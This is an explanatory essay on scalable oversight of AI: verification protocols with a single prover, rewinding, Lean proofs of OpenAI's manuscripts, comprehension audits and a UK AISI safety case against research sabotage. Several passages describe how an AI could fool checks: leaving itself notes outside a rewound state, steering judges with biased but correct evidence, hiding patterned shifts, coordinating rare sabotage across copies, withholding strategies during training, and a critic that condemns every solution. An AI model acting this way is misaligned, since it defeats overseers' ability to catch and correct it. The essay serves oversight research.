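Bob's job in this protocol is mechanical enough that an ordinary program could probably do it, so the overseer may not need a second AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* studies proofs with a single prover, without assuming that the prover is truthful.

The overseer starts with a fixed program that makes many queries to an oracle, a black box such as human judgment or a large database, and combines the answers. The prover runs the program and reports the result. The overseer wants to check that result with only a few queries to the oracle.

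Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no method can do this for every program. If the result depends on every answer being right, the overseer has to check every answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To get a wrong result, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so a modest number of random checks will probably find a false one.

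Random checks alone aren't enough. Because later questions may depend on earlier answers, a prover could give true answers to questions that the program would never have asked. It could also make up its list of questions and answers as the checks go along. In the most efficient protocol for robust computations, the prover first commits to the full list by sending a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if the prover changed the list. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, using this list, asks exactly those questions and produces the reported result. Finally, the overseer picks random entries, and the prover reveals them for checking against the oracle.

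This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give versions secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the overseer's work in those versions still grows with the size of the computation.

One known way to avoid the robustness condition is to require the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Checking a single random point is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. One can rewrite a database in this form, but the random point will almost never correspond to a real question, so a person couldn't supply the answer.

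*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) offers another option, which replaces other assumptions with trust in somebody who signs the oracle's answers. That might suit a database whose owner can sign every entry. If the oracle is human judgment, people would still have to give each answer before anyone could sign it.

### Which tasks are robust

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from people. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

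The contract-drafting example from the work on doubly-efficient debate may be fragile. If a contract has one bad passage among 300, checking 76 passages at random would miss it about 75% of the time. The same problem arises when a model decides which laws a company has broken and the evidence of a violation is on one page out of hundreds. A second debater that could read everything would point to that page. Removing the opponent therefore makes checking less reliable when an argument is fragile but another AI system could easily find its flaw.

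*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, and leaves formalising this to future work. Repetition protects against occasional human mistakes, but it can make random checks less effective against a lying prover. Suppose a result depends on 100 judgments, all of which must be positive. A prover who falsifies one has changed 1% of the answers. If nine people make each judgment, the prover has to falsify five answers out of 900, or 0.56%, so a random check is less likely to find one. To help catch lies, redundancy would have to make a single lie show up in many places.

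### Rewinding the model

When the prover is an AI system, the overseer may control the computer it runs on. She can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else, leaving the model with no memory of the first question. Guan and colleagues use this in what they call rewindable interactive proofs. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule similarly let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater.

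As in *How to Avoid Debate*, the overseer has a fixed, robust program. She also reads the program once in advance, and can reuse that preparation for every later input. The check then has three parts:

1. The prover runs the program and fixes a long record of every answer and every step. The record uses an error-correcting code, which spreads information out so that two different records differ in many places.
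2. The overseer reads a few symbols of the record to check that the steps fit together and lead to the reported result. Before each question, she restores the prover to its state just after it fixed the record.
3. She picks some of the oracle's answers at random, recovers them from the record with the prover's help, and checks them against the oracle.

Without rewinding, a lying prover could adapt each reply to the questions it had already heard, as McIlroy's comparison function did with quicksort. Restoring the saved state prevents this, so the prover doesn't need to commit to its record cryptographically. The guarantee therefore holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues are wary of relying on cryptography for AI oversight. They mention recent results, found by AI systems and still under review, that would weaken one widely used kind of cryptography.

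They tested the protocol with the kind of digit-recognising judge that Irving and colleagues had used, which sees only six pixels of an image. Their program showed this judge many random views of one image, each a set of six pixels, and reported whether more than half of the judge's answers were a given digit. The overseer had to check that result with at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong one.

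| Views | Judge's answers that the overseer checked | Time to run the whole program | Overseer's time, as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>8</sup> (256) | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 2<sup>16</sup> (about 66,000) | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 |
| 2<sup>22</sup> (about 4 million) | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

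The number of checks hardly changed because it depends on robustness, not size. Typically, about 31% of the judge's answers would have had to change to reverse the result. Each random check would therefore miss a lie at most 69% of the time, and all 76 checks would miss it about once in two trillion tries.

Checking became faster than running the program at about seven million views. The threshold was this high because the judge's answers were already in a table and took almost no time to look up. If a person or a large model had to produce each answer, the protocol would start to save time on much smaller programs. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly, or 0.9 seconds at the largest size.

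The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it provides little evidence about real oversight. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated a majority by sampling about 76 views herself, without a prover. They also selected 50 images whose results were robust. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, so the experiment did not test protection against cheating, which rests on the mathematical proof. In a second experiment, which involved no human judgment or other oracle, their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as a leading cryptographic proof system.

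Rewinding fails if the prover can store anything outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write files, send messages or use another online service could leave itself a note about an earlier question and read it after the overseer restores the saved state. The overseer would have to cut off all such access during the check, or rewind everything the agent can reach. She would also need control of the machine, which an outside auditor who uses a model over the internet doesn't normally have. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring, although copying a large model's state takes time and the protocol restores it before every question.

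### Whose answers count as correct

All these guarantees define a correct answer as the one the oracle would give, so these protocols, like prover-estimator debate, can't correct people who are consistently wrong. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's objection to sensitive arguments doesn't help, because a majority made up of misjudged papers can be stable. The risk is realistic, since Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

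*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the two problems by treating oversight as a procedure, M, that uses human answers, H. A proof system can show that an AI system followed M, but someone still has to argue that M(H), the outcome of the procedure with real people's answers, is safe. M can consult more people if their answers are merely inconsistent, but it has to be designed to cope with systematic errors.

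Even small disagreements with the judge can make an honest Alice look like a liar. Suppose she mispredicts the judge's answer to 2% of the subclaims at the bottom. Over 293 debates she would lose about six, although a single loss is supposed to expose a liar. A lying Alice who made the same mistakes might lose only about 4% of her debates. The overseer could still tell them apart by comparing how often each loses, but would need many more debates and a good estimate of the normal error rate.

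The agreed rule can be wrong too. Suppose 66 papers support an assumption, but all use the same survey, which has an unnoticed flaw. Each paper looks sound when the judge reads it, so Alice wins every debate. The sampling works as intended, and the mistake is in counting the papers as 66 separate pieces of evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that such problems will be worse when AI systems do the research, because shared training data and methods may make their errors more alike than human researchers' errors. A forum version, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that existing methods such as debate don't have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

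### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can influence what the overseer believes about more than the question being debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance. Nobody asked why the bridge is unsafe, and nobody in the debate has a reason to dispute the suggestion of neglect. The judge reaches the right verdict, but she may also come to believe that the owner was negligent, as the debater intended.

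An AI system can bias its choice of output without making an error whenever a task has several correct answers. Suppose it has to find one violation in a company's records, which contain three in the sales department and one in accounting. A random search would find a sales violation three times out of four. A system biased toward blaming accounting could report the accounting violation every time, and its answer would always be correct.

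To measure how much a debater can convey in this way, Holland, Zhu and Xue use a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts the probability of each step in a computation. The judge tolerates small errors, so Alice can shift every prediction slightly up or down depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. They prove that small shifts barely change her chance of winning, while the information in the transcript grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift.

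Information leaks slowly in their model. Even when the final answer is fairly insensitive to errors, the largest shift their theorem treats as safe for Alice is about 1 in 2,400. She would need roughly six million rounds to reveal most of one yes-or-no fact. But this measures what someone could infer statistically from the transcript, not what a reader comes to believe. Well-chosen evidence about a bridge could influence a judge much sooner, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

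Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting Bob object if Alice's predictions have been off in the same direction over many recent rounds. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her predictions by a large enough constant amount wins less than 1% of the time. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many rounds, and the judge must examine them all. Alice could probably also avoid detection by alternating upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern, so that they cancel out on average. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they study, not to keep hidden information out of the transcript.

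Random sampling leaves a debater less room to select evidence. In the debate about 99 papers, Alice has to take a position on every paper, and the judge reads the one Bob draws. But she still decides how to divide the original claim and how to word each part.

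## Accepting only work that can be checked

The protocols for stable arguments reject some true claims because an honest system can't defend them in a checkable form. An overseer can adopt a similar policy without a debate, by refusing any work that the system can't show to be correct.

Accepting only work that can be checked also changes what training rewards. In an earlier example, 30% of answers had a flaw, and the overseer rewarded every answer unless it found one. Long answers earned more than brief ones because the overseer missed more of their flaws. Suppose the overseer instead rewards only answers it has confirmed, and can confirm 90% of the correct brief answers but only 20% of the correct long ones. If it never confirms a wrong answer, brief answers earn the reward 63% of the time and long ones 14%, so training favours answers that are easy to check.

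### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have the strictest check of this kind. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and checks whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. It does this as reliably for a convoluted proof as for a clear one, so an AI system gains little by making its proof hard to follow.

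Without a proof checker such as Lean, only experts can establish whether a research-level proof is correct, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In August 2026 the company published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.

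The next release, on 6 October, was much larger. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and said some results without Lean proofs could be flawed.

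OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 papers are only 2.4% of the total, but few people could have read much of the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

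A Lean proof settles whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. One could write it formally as the statement that for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, for which (p − q)<sup>2</sup> is at most 4.

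In ordinary arithmetic, this is a correct way to state the conjecture. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result never goes below zero, so 11 − 17 is 0. If p and q are natural numbers in Lean, any two primes above n satisfy the statement, with the smaller one as p. The statement is then easy to prove, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though the statement has almost nothing to do with twin primes.

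Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim. Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but a system that writes the statement as well as the proof can also hide a flaw in the statement.

A formal proof also can't show whether a result is new or important. Several mathematicians doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the questions as well as answering them.

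None of these critics claims that the model or the company meant to make checking difficult. Hundreds of manuscripts burden referees whatever the intention, and some are hard to read. One mathematician said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

For a capable system, formalising a proof may not take much extra work. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. But this is a single case, and the method works only for claims that somebody can state formally. Nobody can write a Lean theorem that a contract is fair or that a research plan is sensible.

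### Testing whether people understand what they approve

Companies rely on people to review and approve work that has no formal proof, and these reviewers increasingly have to check programs and experiments produced by AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of this work may overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he and his colleagues have no choice but to have another copy of the model read what the first one produced.

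Under one proposal, a company would hold back work if the people responsible couldn't show that they understood it. Auditors with long-term access to the company would choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution could include hundreds of AI agent runs. The auditors would then give short notice and spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people who directed the work and accepted its results. These people could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

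For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions about it, though no single person has to understand everything. Between them, the contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the industry already understands.

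Contributors fail the audit if they have one critical gap in their knowledge. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the contributors fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors could examine a random sample of contributions instead of all of them. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit because their contributors don't understand them well enough, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to detect. But if a system has hidden something harmful in one of 1,000 contributions, 17 random audits have only a 1.7% chance of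 even selecting it. Auditors can also look for warning signs, such as very little human review, but a harmful contribution may not show any.

Passing an audit doesn't show that the work is correct. In Leike's example, an engineer might accurately explain how a program works without realising that its source of randomness contains a backdoor.

No company has tried these audits yet, but Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in openly published projects from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code with detectable AI use fell to 36% of the earlier rate, while the figure for other code fell to 46%.

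These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups of code. Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding, since clean code may need fewer.

### How mistakes in checking add up

People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues analyse this in a dialogue where a language model makes a claim and a person asks for details to check. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one check fails or time runs out, so the model can't get a claim accepted by stalling.

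Two things can go wrong in each check. Even a check that the person carries out correctly may pass a false claim, with a probability of at most q. She may also carry it out incorrectly, with a probability of at most e. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong, and a true claim fails every one. If the model always answers adequately, the limits after n checks are:

- The chance of accepting a false claim is at most [1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)]<sup>n</sup>.
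- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

One of their examples is a claim about the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying them by hand takes a lot of work. The person can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which is much quicker. If the product is wrong, this test exposes the error at least half the time, so q is 0.5. Suppose she makes a mistake in at most 2% of the tests:

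| Checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Highest chance of rejecting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 33% |

More checks protect a person better against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. One thorough check isn't always better than several less thorough ones. In a numerical example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who checked a claim by multiplying the matrices directly could make a mistake and accept a false claim 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five random tests reduced this to 3.3% and still accepted at least 91% of true claims. But these results depend on how demanding each task was assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it also met both their targets, for rejecting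 false claims and accepting true ones.

Random checks are much less useful when every part of a claim has to be right. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet ten requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, q is 0.9. With the same 2% rate of mistakes, she needs 30 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, but with that many checks she might reject a good one 45% of the time. She would do better to check all ten requirements once.

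The limits hold whatever else the model does, but only if it can't raise the person's rate of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the method has to justify the rate they assume, even for a hostile model. Steering could defeat the limits by making the actual rate higher. If confusing answers made the person get 40% of her checks wrong, a false claim could survive five of the matrix tests 17% of the time, while she still believed the limit was 3.5%.

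They didn't measure how often people make such mistakes. In their simulations, a second language model took the person's place, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not others. They also cite experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### A safety case that allows rare errors

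Even a very careful overseer will therefore accept some wrong work. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking a system will be safe where it is used. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case covers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers reset the data centre after each run.

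The developers train the system through debate, and would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

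The second and third claims allow for rare errors, so the fourth has to show that those errors won't lead to harm. UK AISI can't tell which errors the judges will miss, so it assumes that each one is as harmful as possible. It then argues that sabotage would take several bad actions in the same run, and that the system won't take that many without being caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run has 500 actions, that 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and that sabotage takes five bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about one run in 6,000 will contain five or more. But a system could have the same average error rate by behaving perfectly in nine runs out of ten and taking five bad actions in the other. Copies of the system could do this without communicating, because each could misbehave with a 10% probability. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on the errors in a single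 run as well as on their average.

The test for final papers would be stricter, because the developers would use a paper only if it held up in several debates in a row. Prover-estimator debate would also reject unstable arguments. UK AISI sees this rejection as a problem for usefulness, not safety.

UK AISI doesn't think developers could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One gap is in the first claim. A model might avoid trying strategies that would earn more reward so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

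### When one failure is too many

The idea that a system can be safe despite rare errors comes from Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. People then care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

In such a situation, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can train the system on the decisions that come up. If the mix of cases changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. Retraining would also limit the damage if the system steered towards a new kind of case, as long as somebody eventually recognised the bad decisions.

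Christiano's formal goal is for the system's total loss to exceed an aligned system's by at most about ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If a bad decision costs at most £10 and retraining takes 100 decisions, the limit after a million decisions is about £1 million, or £1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is about 10p per decision. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simpler learning problems, but Christiano argues only informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

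If one decision could cost £1 billion, the same formula would allow a loss of £100 trillion over the first million decisions, so the limit would be worthless. A system could make a million harmless decisions and then do all its damage with the next one, and retraining it afterwards would be too late. UK AISI says that its third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings. As a partial remedy, it suggests checking and training on proposed actions before the system carries them out.

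Low stakes don't make bad work easier to recognise, though. Christiano begins by assuming a perfect measure of how good each decision is, and he considers finding a good enough measure the main difficulty. If nobody can see the flaw in a certain kind of output, retraining will keep rewarding it. He also warns that a world where every decision is low-stakes could still be dangerous, because things could get worse in many small steps that people don't understand.

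### What refusal costs

Refusing unchecked work is most valuable when one failure could be disastrous, but it also means turning away good work. An overseer who accepted only OpenAI's formalised results would set aside 58% of the main ones, many of which are probably correct. Kirchner and colleagues also found a smaller gain in accuracy when they trained models to write solutions that were easy to check.

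An overseer who rejects work that can't be checked can still get some use from it. For example, a mathematician can look for ideas in an unformalised manuscript without relying on its theorem. The overseer can also let a system revise and resubmit rejected work, but only a limited number of times, because each attempt gives a false claim another chance to pass. If a false claim has a 3.5% chance of passing each review, a system that submits 20 independent versions of it has about a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted.

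The rule also becomes harder to follow as the system produces more. OpenAI had Lean proofs for all ten results in August, but for 42% of the main results in October. A company that had promised to use only checked work would have had a strong reason to make an exception. The drop doesn't show that anybody relaxed a rule, since the company labelled the later manuscripts as raw data and plans to add more formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

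Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to put similar pressure on comprehension audits. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail its work. They think the best protection would be outside rules that bind all competing companies, with auditors the companies can't choose.

A strict rule can also give critics too much power. In older forms of debate, a critic has to identify a flaw to win. If critics could block work just by claiming that it must contain a flaw somewhere, they could stop any long and honest argument with no effort. The critic in the July 2026 experiment learned to condemn every solution, which shows how a model might use that power.

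The OpenAI manuscripts drew both kinds of criticism. Once somebody had found the sign error, the company could act on it within a day. Sutherland reasonably expects some of the other proofs to contain errors, but he doesn't say which ones, so his criticism is a reason to check the collection but not to reject any particular paper. An overseer could treat an AI critic's vague objections the same way, as grounds for asking the author for a formal proof or a more detailed argument.

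She could also measure how informative such objections are by giving the critic informal versions of results that already have Lean proofs, mixed with copies that contain planted errors. If the critic objects to both equally often, its objections contain no information. If it objects mainly to the flawed copies, the overseer has some reason to ask for more proof when the critic objects, even if the critic can't point to the flaw.
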